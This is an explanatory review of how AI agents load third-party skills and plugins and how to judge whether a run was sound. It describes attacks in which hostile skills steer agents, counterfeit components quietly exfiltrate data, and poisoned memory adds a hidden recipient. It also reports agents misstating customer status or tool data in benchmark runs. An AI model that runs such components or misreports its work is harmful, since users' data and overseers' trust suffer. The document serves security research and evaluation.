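# Execution-path integrity of AI agents that use untrusted skills or plugins

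## How agents load and run third-party skills and plugins

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as opening files, running commands or contacting other services. People extend these agents with components that strangers wrote, much as they add extensions to a web browser. Execution-path integrity means that everything the agent did to reach a result was permitted and served the task. A result can be correct even when this property is violated. For example, a component can return exactly the file the user asked for but also copy a private document somewhere else, or first send the agent through a series of pointless and expensive steps. How this can happen depends on how an agent gets from a request to an action, what a component consists of, and whose permissions it uses when it runs.

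### The agent loop

The model only produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, handles everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. GitHub's Copilot works the same way, and according to GitHub's *The agent loop*, every call to the model includes the full history, including all earlier tool calls and their results. Text returned by a tool therefore remains in the model's input on later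 calls.

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again. It then reports that it has fixed the bug and all three tests pass. A user who reads only this closing message learns little about the steps that led to it. Bolin points out that the primary output of a coding agent is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine.

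A *tool* is a function that the harness can run at the model's request. It appears in the prompt as a name, a short description and a schema for its arguments. The list in Bolin's example includes a shell for running commands, a planning tool, a web search and a weather forecast. The forecast comes from a *tool server*, a program that provides functions for agents to call. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in November 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N separate integrations. With MCP, any compliant agent can discover and call what any compliant server offers.

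This convenience reduces control. A tool server can change its list of tools during a conversation. The Codex sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, covers only Codex's own shell tool. Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers must provide their own guardrails.

### What a skill contains

A *skill* gives an agent a way of doing a job, which may involve several tools that each provide an operation. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues report that several dozen agent products have adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex.

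Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. The file starts with a header containing a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow the header in ordinary prose, with no restrictions on format. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and material such as templates.

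*Convergent Detour Hijacking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a skill as s = (d, b, f), where d is the description, b the instruction body and f the implementation, the code that runs when the agent invokes the skill. This notation is useful because each part takes effect at a different point in the run. Reference documents have no separate symbol, but they behave like a continuation of b because the agent reads them as text when the body points to them.

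A *plugin* is a larger package. According to Anthropic, a plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, is a folder that can combine skills with MCP servers, hooks, further agents and other parts, so that a user installs them all together. A hook is code that can intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. The word "plugin" had another meaning in 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT Plugins ran entirely on their providers' servers, put no code on the user's machine and had to be reviewed before publication. OpenAI shut them down in April 2024.

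### Progressive disclosure

An agent with many skills cannot keep all their instructions in its prompt. The standard solution is progressive disclosure, in which the agent gets a short description of every skill and the full text of only a few. Loading has three stages.

1. At startup the harness places the name and description of every installed skill in the prompt, at a cost of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a fragment of one).
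2. When a request arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions. If one seems relevant, the agent reads that skill's whole SKILL.md, for which the specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens.
3. If the instructions refer to further files, the agent opens those it needs, and if they call for a script, it runs the script.

An agent uses fewer tokens if it loads skills' descriptions instead of their full instructions. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has 53 skills in its default registry. Their descriptions would take up about 5,300 tokens, while their full instructions would take up 265,000 if each were the recommended maximum length.

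Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) follows one skill, for handling PDF documents, through these stages. At first, the prompt contains only the skill's name and description. The model then issues a command to read SKILL.md and, because the user wants a form filled in, reads a second file with instructions about forms. The skill also includes a script that extracts the form fields from a PDF, which the agent can run without loading either the script or the PDF into its context. Li and colleagues note that only the script's output is returned, so the model gets a result without having seen the code that produced it. An agent can read a script like any other file, but the loading procedure doesn't require it to.

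Liu and colleagues formalize the same process. A router takes the task x and the descriptions d of all installed skills, and returns the subset to load. At each step t, a planner takes the task, the d and b of each loaded skill, and the history so far, and outputs a skill u(t) and arguments a(t). That skill's implementation returns a reply, r(t) = f(a(t)), and the history grows by the triple (u(t), a(t), r(t)). The router and planner need not be separate programs. In the systems Li and colleagues describe, the language model itself selects the relevant skills and then acts on their instructions.

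The publisher of a skill therefore writes text that influences the agent both when it selects skills and when it plans. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) observes that planners select skills almost entirely from descriptive metadata and do not monitor how a skill behaves when it runs. Once the agent has loaded a skill, the body can change which steps the agent takes, their order, and which other skills it uses. The format has no mechanism for checking that the body matches the description. Liu and colleagues add that a loaded skill can shape the plan through b even if the agent never invokes f. A skill with no code can thus change what an agent does, and a log that lists only invoked skills would omit it.

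A skill's publisher only partly determines how its scripts run, because the agent composes the command. According to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), the agent bases the command on the user's request, the SKILL.md file and whatever content it is processing at the time. The command can therefore include text from a stranger's email or web page.

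### Registries and their size

Users mostly get these components from a *registry*, a public catalogue that many products call a marketplace. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a user first adds a catalogue and then installs individual plugins from it. Claude Code adds Anthropic's official catalogue the first time a user starts it interactively. Others can create a catalogue with just a git repository that contains a properly formatted catalogue file, according to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*.

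Anyone can upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's companion registry. *VeriGrey* (2026) reports that the second most downloaded skill there lets an agent browse the registry and add new skills by itself. An agent with this skill may install a stranger's skill without a person making that decision.

No census of the ecosystem exists, and the published figures are rough. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format's appearance in late 2025, most of them community-contributed and unvetted. Li and colleagues put the community marketplaces at hundreds of thousands of packages and note that the major ones require no security review before publication. These totals probably count many skills more than once, because copies persist in downstream repositories, and a listing doesn't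 show that anyone runs the skill. Even so, there are far too many skills for any buyer or manual reviewer to read more than a small fraction of them. Researchers have already found malicious skills among the listings.

### Whose authority a component uses

On a developer's own machine, a skill or plugin normally runs with the rights of the person who installed it. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) lists what these rights cover, including the terminal, local files, and the environment variables in which developers often keep access keys. Because the operating system has no separate account for the skill's author, a script that the agent starts can open anything the user can open and send it over any connection the user has.

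A skill's text can also influence the agent, which reads it as guidance on how to do its work. The description enters the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, and the body is added as an extension of it. Nothing marks either as untrusted. Li and colleagues note that models differ in how they resolve conflicts between a skill's instructions and the user's request. A skill that does steer the agent can make it what *RuntimeTickets* (2026) calls a *confused deputy*, an old computer security term for a program that holds legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

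A skill may tell the agent to use the network, but *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that naming a capability in a skill does not grant permission to use it. The host application controls that permission. The skill format has an experimental field, allowed-tools, in which an author lists tools for advance approval, but hosts treat it differently. Claude Code takes the field into account, whereas Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on the same loop, ignores it. Even where a host honours the field, a skill's instructions can outlast the approval. In one documented Claude Code example, the approval covers only the turn in which the user invoked the skill, while the instructions can stay in the context afterwards.

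A skill's authority therefore depends on the particular installation. The same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with full local privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation modes Claude Code now offers. Publishers can sign components, and hosts can restrict their permissions. Without such measures, one approval at installation covers every later session and any subsequent changes the author makes to the skill.

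### One honest run, event by event

*SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which agents find, install and run third-party code for everyday jobs, such as removing personal data from a document. The agent has seven tools, which let it search for candidates, open a result page, list files, read a file, install a package, execute it and retrieve the output. Each trial starts in a fresh workspace, and only traffic between the agent and the model may leave the sandbox. The logs record what the agent looked at and what it ran. They identify code by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the files' contents that changes if a file is altered.

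The following illustrative run uses those tools and log entries, with invented file names and the component packaged as a skill. The user asks for a copy of a letter with names, addresses and phone numbers removed.

| Event | What the record holds | Part of the model's context? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user makes the request | The wording of the request; the file letter.txt | Request yes, letter not yet |
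| 2. The agent searches for a redaction component | The query; three candidates in the order displayed | Yes |
| 3. The agent opens a result page | Which candidate it opened | Yes |
| 4. The agent lists the package's files | SKILL.md, redact.py, rules.py | Yes |
| 5. The agent reads SKILL.md | The file name and the instructions | Yes |
| 6. The agent reads redact.py | The file name and the code | Yes |
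| 7. The agent installs the package | The hash of the installed version | Only a notice of success |
| 8. The agent executes redact.py | The command, its arguments, the hash of the code that ran | Command and arguments |
| 9. The script does its work | One process starts, reads letter.txt and rules.py, and writes letter-redacted.txt; it opens no connection and touches no other file | No |
| 10. The script returns | A reply that the redaction succeeded | Yes |
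| 11. The agent retrieves the output | The redacted letter | Yes |
| 12. The agent answers the user | The closing message and the attached file | Yes |

The agent in this run never opened rules.py, although redact.py depends on it. The run still counts as honest because of the contents of the ninth event, the one event that never reached the model. If the user had installed the skill earlier, the run would have started with the skill's description already in the prompt, without the search and installation.

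An *execution path* is the ordered record of what an agent did in one run: the components it loaded, the calls it made, their arguments, the replies, and the side effects. Many papers call this a "trajectory", though they differ on what it includes. Liu and colleagues use triples of the skill, the arguments and the reply. The message stream that Anthropic documents for its Agent SDK similarly contains tool calls, tool results and, at the end, token usage and cost. Either would capture the calls and replies in the table but not the ninth event. If redact.py had also written an unredacted copy of the letter to another folder and returned the same reply, the triples would be identical. Xu and colleagues capture such side effects by recording process events in the sandbox, outside the conversation between agent and model. A complete execution path needs a second source of this kind.

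## What path integrity means, and why a correct output does not prove it

Even with a complete record of a run, judging whether the run was sound requires a standard. Researchers have proposed several, and the four below each compare the path with something different: a list of forbidden effects, a run without the suspect component, a written procedure, or the user's intent.

### Forbidden effects and needless steps

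Xu and colleagues attach a *task contract*, c = (q, X, V, B), to each job in their test environment. Here q is the user's request, X is a fixed set of test inputs, V is a test of the output, and B is a list of events that must not occur during the run. For the redaction job, V would compare the returned letter with a correct redaction, and B might list any network transmission and any write outside the output folder. V is an *output check*, a test based only on the request and the returned result. Searching the log for events in B is a *process check*, a test based on what happened during the run.

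For each run, T equals 1 if the output passes V, and H equals 1 if the log contains an event from B. The run is a safe success only if T(1 − H) = 1. When T and H are both 1, the run has an *altered path*, meaning that it produces the requested result but includes an effect the task does not permit.

The result depends on who writes B and how thoroughly, because any effect missing from B will pass. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists what is permitted instead. Its task specification consists of a goal, conditions that must hold, a set of authorized actions and a resource budget, and a run complies with policy only if every action belongs to the authorized set. This catches unforeseen effects but also rejects harmless actions that nobody thought to authorize.

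A list of forbidden effects also does not prevent wasted work, because an agent can stay within its permissions and still do far more than the task needs. Liu and colleagues observe that each extra step can look plausible on its own, so they judge whether steps were necessary by comparing the run with a *clean run* of the same task, in the same setting, without the suspect component. If the run with the component reaches the requested result through steps the task did not need, it has an *inflated path*.

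This comparison is useful because it doesn't require agreement on one correct sequence of steps. But it needs a stable baseline, and agents vary from run to run even without interference. *ClawTrack* (2026), which grades agents' steps as well as their results, describes a run with no attacker that had a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38. The agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it happened to find the answer. A single long run with a component and a single short run without it are therefore weak evidence against the component. An evaluator needs repeated runs with and without it.

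### Correct results that break the rules

A company that deploys an agent usually has rules of its own, such as checking a customer's identity before paying a refund. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, make compliance with such rules the standard. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts what an agent does into reads, writes and messages to the user, and then looks for contradictions among these, the written policy and the data that the tools returned. It has four integrity conditions:

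- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions followed the rules.
- *Policy faithfulness*: what the agent told the user about the rules was true.
- *Execution consistency*: the agent did what it claimed to have done.
- *Data faithfulness*: the prices, dates and other details it reported match what the tools returned.

Two further conditions require the agent to respect the user's explicit wishes and answer the user's direct questions. Each of the six conditions scores 0 or 1. The method multiplies these scores by the benchmark's own success score, so a single violation makes the result zero. A *corrupt success* is a run that the benchmark counts as successful but that violates at least one condition.

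Cao and colleagues applied this to τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agents ran on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, GPT-4.1 played the customers, and each agent attempted every task four times. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts against the policy. Between 27% (GPT-5) and 78% (Mistral) of the successes were corrupt. In the shop tasks, Mistral originally led Kimi by 0.68 to 0.61, but when the six conditions were applied, Kimi led by 0.27 to 0.16. No model completed more than 24% of the tasks in either domain correctly and compliantly on all four attempts.

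In one of the GPT-5 runs, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to a human colleague and described her as a Gold member in the summary. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the agent had made the required lookup and left the database unchanged. The colleague would have had good reason to grant her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

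GPT-5 was both one of the models tested and the judge in this study, which could have biased the results. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms on those tasks, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The score also counts a misquoted baggage allowance and an unauthorized cancellation as equally disqualifying, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

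The share of successful runs found to contain violations depends heavily on which rules a study applies. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. But one very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which need not affect the outcome. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Levy and colleagues of web agents that had to follow a policy on safe actions, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved violations.

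These failures were the agents' own and involved no hostile component. A better output check would have caught some of them. In one airline run, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m., an error that comparing the message with the timetable would have revealed. Corrupt success therefore includes both failures that no output check can find and failures that τ-bench's checks didn't cover.

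### Tracing actions to the user's intent

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, start from an analogy with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source program. An agent, on their view, should likewise preserve the user's intent as it turns a request into file operations and network calls. They break this down into four conditions:

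- *Instruction Integrity*: every action goes back to an instruction from the authenticated user, and not to text that someone planted in an email or a web page.
- *Data Flow Integrity*: data passing through the arguments of tool calls respects limits based on its origin. An agent may read access keys while debugging a program, but it must not put them in an outgoing email.
- *Judgment Integrity*: irrelevant material in what the agent reads does not change its decisions.
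- *Tool Integrity*: every component keeps to its declared interface and documented behaviour, without hidden side effects.

Let J(q, d) be the agent's decision on a query q after it has read untrusted data d, and let δ be an addition to d that leaves the right answer unchanged. Judgment Integrity holds if J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every such δ. For example, when an agent reviews a scientific paper, adding self-praise to the paper should not raise its score.

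Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are together sufficient to prevent an attacker from corrupting a run. At any step, an agent is reasoning, constructing an action or executing one. Judgment Integrity protects the reasoning, Instruction Integrity and Data Flow Integrity protect the choice of a tool and its arguments, and Tool Integrity protects the execution.

This is a convincing survey of where attacks can enter, but much of the difficulty now lies in the definitions. Someone can know that δ is irrelevant only if they already know what a correct reasoner would conclude without it. Qu and colleagues anticipate the objection that Judgment Integrity is too vague, and answer that defining it at least identifies a gap that existing defences overlook. They also anticipate the objection that the whole property is too strong, and reply that formal verification defines correctness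 for entire programs even though its techniques struggle with all but modest-sized ones. They compared eleven existing defences with the four conditions and found that none fully meets all four. Their standard helps identify what a defence does not cover, but nobody can yet apply it to a log to test whether the run met it.

### Four variants of the redaction run

The standards often agree on blatant cases and disagree on the rest. Suppose that in the honest redaction run, the contract forbids network transmissions and writes outside the output folder, and the user's employer's only relevant rule is that personal data must not leave the machine. Each of the following variants of that run returns the same redacted letter.

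- *Secret upload*: redact.py also sends the unredacted letter to the skill's publisher, and SKILL.md does not mention it.
- *Declared telemetry*: redact.py sends the publisher its version number and running time, as SKILL.md announces.
- *Health checks*: SKILL.md tells the agent to check the free disk space, the system load and the installed software versions before it redacts anything.
- *Backup*: redact.py saves an unredacted copy of the letter in a backup folder. SKILL.md does not mention this, though many users would be glad of it.

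| Variant | Forbidden effects | Clean run | Stated procedure | User's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret upload | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Declared telemetry | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Three health checks | Passes | Fails | Passes | Unclear |
| Unrequested backup | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |

All these verdicts depend on a record of what redact.py did while running, not just the list of invoked skills that Liu and colleagues compare. Of Qu and colleagues' conditions, only Tool Integrity catches the secret upload. The user asked for a redaction, so the agent's call is appropriate, and its arguments contain nothing more sensitive than a file name, but the script itself uploads the letter.

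Under the intent standard, the telemetry differs from the secret upload because it is disclosed, and a component that does what its documentation says satisfies Tool Integrity. But the agent read that documentation and the user quite possibly did not, so it is a stretch to say the user intended the transmission. The contract avoids this problem by forbidding all transmissions, declared or not, and an author who wants to allow telemetry must write an exception.

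The health checks cause the most trouble. Procedure-Aware Evaluation includes an efficiency score that would register unnecessary calls, but that score is not among the six conditions that can disqualify a run. Where no explicit policy exists, Cao and colleagues use the agent's instructions as the procedure. If a skill's body counts as part of those instructions, the three checks become required steps, and an agent that sensibly skipped them would violate the procedure. The intent standard has a related weakness. Qu and colleagues allow a user to delegate trust to outside content, for example by telling an agent to follow a recipe, and they treat the resulting actions as authorized within the delegated scope. Their definition does not specify whether installing a redaction skill delegates authority to inspect the disk.

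None of the four verdicts depends on whether the backup was useful. A user who loses the original will be grateful for the copy, but one who wanted the personal data gone from the machine will not. An evaluator cannot tell from the log which of these the user was, though the agent could have asked.

In practice, the contract and the clean run are the easier standards to apply, because both depend on events that can be logged. A written procedure and an account of the user's intent are more useful beforehand, for deciding which events to forbid.

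### The nonidentifiability argument

All four standards need information about the path. Xu and colleagues prove that an evaluator who lacks it cannot make up for the lack by examining the output more cleverly. Their proposition has four premises:

1. An honest run and a compromised run have the same task contract, and so the same request q, and the same input x.
2. Both return the same output y, and y passes the output check.
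3. The compromised run contains a forbidden event and the honest run does not.
4. The evaluator sees only q, x and y.

By the first two premises and the last, the evaluator receives identical information in both cases, so it has the same probability s of calling either run compromised. This probability is 0 or 1 if the evaluator follows a fixed rule, and can lie anywhere between if it involves chance. If the two runs are equally likely, the evaluator is right with probability ½ · s + ½ · (1 − s), which equals ½ for any s. A stronger model or a longer list of grading criteria can change s, but cannot change the probability of being right.

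The mathematics almost restates the premises, so what matters is whether the second premise can hold in practice, which requires that someone can build a component whose output is indistinguishable from an honest one's. Xu and colleagues call such a component a *functional counterfeit*. It matches the output of honest alternatives on every tested input but adds a forbidden effect. They built a benchmark of these counterfeits, and agents ran them. In principle, building one need not be hard, because the added effect doesn't have to touch the computation that produces the output.

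### Ways around the argument

Xu and colleagues claim equivalence only for the inputs they fixed in advance, so testing other letters could expose a counterfeit that redacts worse than the original. More tests would not expose a counterfeit that contains the honest code unchanged and does something extra, because its outputs match the honest ones on every input. The proof therefore applies to any number of test letters. When outputs do differ, this shows only that the two programs redact differently, which can also be true of two honest programs.

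Most components are presumably honest, and an evaluator who knows this can easily exceed ½ accuracy without being able to tell honest runs from compromised ones. If a share p of runs is compromised and the evaluator flags both kinds at the same rate s, its accuracy is p · s + (1 − p) · (1 − s), which is at most the larger of p and 1 − p. With one compromised run in a hundred, an evaluator that always answers "honest" is right 99% of the time and catches no compromised runs. Knowing that a particular publisher has a bad record would help, but that information comes from outside q, x and y.

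*Checking the final state of the environment* is the most substantial of the three replies because it gives the evaluator something new to examine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build these tests, defines an agent's outcome as the state of the environment at the end of the run. For a flight-booking agent, the test is whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent said about it. In the redaction run, comparing the disk before and after would reveal the unrequested backup.

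Whether a snapshot of the final state reveals a forbidden effect depends on the effect. Among the forbidden effects in Xu and colleagues' tasks, a write outside the permitted folder and an unauthorized change to a file's metadata both persist, so a sufficiently broad snapshot can show them. A transmission, a read of an unrelated file or a short-lived extra process may leave nothing behind on the machine. A snapshot also won't show a change that the component reverses before it finishes. If two runs have the same output and the same final state, an evaluator who sees only those cannot tell the runs apart. The health checks and the secret upload are both examples.

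### Grading results or grading steps

Many people who build evaluations still prefer to grade results, for good reasons. Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made specific tool calls in a specific order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee, and such tests break easily. It says "it's often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took."

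According to *DynSTEER* (2026), existing evaluators mostly compare a run with a single reference path. This penalizes legitimate exploration, because tasks in open environments often have several valid solutions. *AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for scoring agents, gives the example of an agent that makes independent tool calls one after another. It may do the job well and still score lower against a reference that makes the calls in parallel. The toolkit lets users list several acceptable paths, but this helps only with paths that someone has thought of in advance.

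Anthropic's advice is narrower than the quotation alone suggests. In the same guide, Anthropic includes tool-call checks and transcript analysis among its methods and urges teams to read transcripts regularly. Its sample refund evaluation requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, limits the refund to $100 and allows at most ten turns. These are all process checks that don't prescribe a complete route.

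In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend strict checks on individual steps for simple tasks with one best solution. If a user asks about today's weather, for instance, the test should confirm that the agent searched the web and did not answer from memory. For complex tasks, they advise against enforcing a rigid sequence and recommend what they call outcome-based checks. However, their example of such a check is a language model that judges whether the agent's chosen steps solved the problem safely, which requires the evaluator to see those steps.

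Result checks can also penalize actions that the rules permit. In one of the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues examined, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules did not allow her to cancel. The agent correctly refused and offered her a new booking instead. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book anything, and the run received full marks. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy permitted, it would have scored zero, because the benchmark treated any change to the database as a failure.

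The objection to step-matching applies mainly to the clean-run standard. Liu and colleagues do not assume a single correct path, which avoids the crudest form of the problem, but an agent that takes an unusual and longer route for a good reason will still look inflated next to its clean runs. The objection also applies to a stated procedure that fixes an order unnecessarily. It has little force against a list of forbidden effects, since an agent may take any route that avoids them. The conditions of Qu and colleagues do not prescribe a sequence either. Some rules are inherently about order. If an agent must verify a customer's identity before it pays a refund, paying first and verifying afterwards is a violation, even though both runs can end with the same verified customer and the same refund.

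## Altered paths: the right result with a forbidden side effect

The skill that makes the secret upload in the redaction example is a functional counterfeit. Xu and colleagues define the term precisely enough to build such components and test whether agents run them.

### What counts as a functional counterfeit

The task contract has fixed test inputs X, an output check V and a set of forbidden events B. Two implementations are output-equivalent if, on every input in X, both finish, return identical outputs and pass V. For that contract and a given environment, a component is a functional counterfeit if it is output-equivalent to every honest candidate but triggers an event from B on every input in X. The honest candidates must not trigger any event from B.

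The contract therefore determines whether the declared telemetry makes its component a counterfeit. The definition is narrow because it requires the forbidden effect to occur on every test input. It excludes components that misbehave only after a certain date or only when they find a file worth stealing, although these are at least as dangerous and a trial run is less likely to expose them.

Functional counterfeits differ from *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text that the agent reads and follows as an instruction. Both can produce a correct result. *ZoneClaw* (2026), which deals with attacks on an agent's long-term memory, uses the term "goal-preserving compromise" for cases where a poisoned memory adds an action and the user's task still succeeds. In one scenario, the agent sends the email the user asked for and blind-copies an outsider. The agent itself composes that forbidden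 action, so the extra address appears in the arguments of its call. With a functional counterfeit, the agent makes the same call it would make to a legitimate component, and the counterfeit's code performs the forbidden action, so a filter that searches for planted instructions can't detect it.

Functional counterfeits also differ from malware that breaks the task. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of malicious tool written with language models. The 1,300 standalone tools each contain a single harmful function, such as searching for stored credentials or encrypting the agent's memory files. A user who asked such a tool for a redacted letter would not get one, and might investigate. The other 5,727 are real tools that keep their advertised behaviour but have a harmful function embedded in them. These are close to functional counterfeits, although the study's automated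 check tested whether the harmful function worked, not whether the output matched that of legitimate alternatives. The average cost of a successful malicious tool ranged from 1.3 cents with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, so the cost is unlikely to deter anyone.

Hu and colleagues add that traditional malware often exploits a system flaw to run its code, but a malicious tool doesn't need to, because the agent itself selects and runs it.

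### The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

The incident that prompted Xu and colleagues' work took place on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and the code to run them. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter there in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). This small model finds and masks personal details such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. It can run on the user's own machine, so text can be redacted before it leaves.

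On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository with nearly the same name, Open-OSS/privacy-filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The publisher had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, but added instructions to run a start-up script. On Windows, the script fetched and ran a program that collected browser passwords and cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and screenshots, and sent them to a server. On Linux and macOS, the attempt failed without an error message. The script took its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without editing the repository.

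The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts behind the likes had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Hugging Face has since removed the repository. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical loader under another account.

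Xu and colleagues write that the repository copied both the model's description and its functionality. HiddenLayer's analysis supports the claim about the description but not the one about functionality. It describes decoy code, with a dummy model, fake training output and a synthetic dataset, and does not report that the copy redacted anything. If it did not, it would have failed an output check and was not a functional counterfeit in the strict sense. HiddenLayer's warning also addresses people who ran the files themselves and mentions no agent that chose the repository. The incident is good evidence that a stranger can copy a trusted component's description and push the copy to the top of a popular list. Experiments are needed to show whether agents would run a copy that also did the job properly.

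### How SINGED sets up the choice

In SINGED, the agent receives an ordinary request and three similarly named sources that claim to fulfil it: the intended implementation, an honest community alternative, and a functional counterfeit. Either honest source is acceptable, so the agent doesn't have to guess which is official. The request doesn't mention security or checking, and no source contains an instruction aimed at the agent. The agent can inspect all the code before installation.

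In three of the five main tasks (document redaction, speech transcription and retrieving a scientific paper), the counterfeit makes a network request that simulates an unauthorized transmission but never leaves the machine. In archive extraction, it writes a file outside the target folder, and in table conversion, it reads an unrelated file.

Before any agent sees a set of three sources, the researchers run all of them on every test input. They accept the set only if it meets four conditions:

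1. *Matching presentation.* The sources advertise the same capability, take the same arguments, and have the same metadata fields and code layout.
2. *Matching output.* On every test input, all three finish, return the same result and pass the output check.
3. *Separate effects.* The honest sources trigger no forbidden event, and the counterfeit triggers exactly one.
4. *Hidden roles.* No visible file or field reveals which source is which.

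The researchers then rotate the display order so that the counterfeit appears equally often in each position. They also vary whether the decisive statement, the code that causes the forbidden effect, is in the file the agent invokes, in a second file imported by the first, or in a third file imported by the second.

Two separate checks score each trial. The output check, or *task oracle*, receives the request, the input, the returned result and the hash of the correct result. The process check, or *process oracle*, receives the hash of the code that ran and the sandbox's event log. Because only the counterfeit can trigger the designated event, the log also shows which source produced the result.

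### What the output check misses

Over N trials, with T marking a correct output and H a forbidden event as before, the benchmark uses three rates:

- *Counterfeit execution rate*: CER = (1/N) · ΣH, the share of trials in which the counterfeit ran.
- *Safe utility*: SU = (1/N) · ΣT(1 − H), the share with a correct output and no forbidden event.
- *Outcome-to-execution gap*: OEG = (1/N) · ΣTH, the share with a correct output and a forbidden event.

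Every correct output belongs to exactly one of the last two groups, so the gap equals the plain success rate minus safe utility. The gap measures how much an output check overstates safe performance.

The largest comparison covered 20 model releases with 75 trials each, or 1,500 trials in total. The agents completed the task in 1,412 trials (94.1%) and ran the counterfeit in 167, so CER = 167/1,500 = 11.1%. All 167 of those trials also produced a correct output, so the gap is also 11.1%. The remaining 1,412 − 167 = 1,245 successes, or 83.0% of all trials, were safe. An evaluator who saw only the outputs would report a 94.1% success rate and, by the nonidentifiability argument, could not tell which successes had involved the counterfeit.

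Results varied widely around the average. North Mini Code ran the counterfeit in 25 of its 75 trials and Mistral Large in 23, while seven releases, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, never ran it. A low rate can also reflect an inability to complete the tasks. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was only 5.3%, but it completed just six tasks and used the counterfeit in four of them. The 20 releases include no Claude or Gemini model.

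### First place on the list

The first test of display order covered four models and 180 trials, and all 180 outputs were correct. The agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of 60 trials when it was listed first, and in none of the 120 trials when it was listed second or third. In a repetition with new trials, they ran it in 17 of 60 trials when it was first, 1 of 60 when it was second and none of 60 when it was third. In the 1,500-trial comparison, the counts for first, second and third place were 162, 2 and 3 out of 500 each. Since the order was randomized and carried no information about safety, the effect of position is well established for this setting.

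Other experiments make the result less surprising. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models a choice between two tools for placing an order. When the tools differed only in tool or server name, all five models picked the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that two models chose the first of two identical listings more often than the second, by 72 percentage points.

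Agents can choose a later option when they have a reason to. When the request was to send an email with someone in copy and only one tool had a CC field, every model tested by Li, Qiao and Gao chose that tool, even when it was listed second. In SINGED, all three sources can do what the user asked, so an agent that doesn't compare their code has little basis for choosing except their order. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that, with two interchangeable services, position bias varied substantially with which two were shown. SINGED's 45-point difference between first place and the others may therefore not hold for other sets of options.

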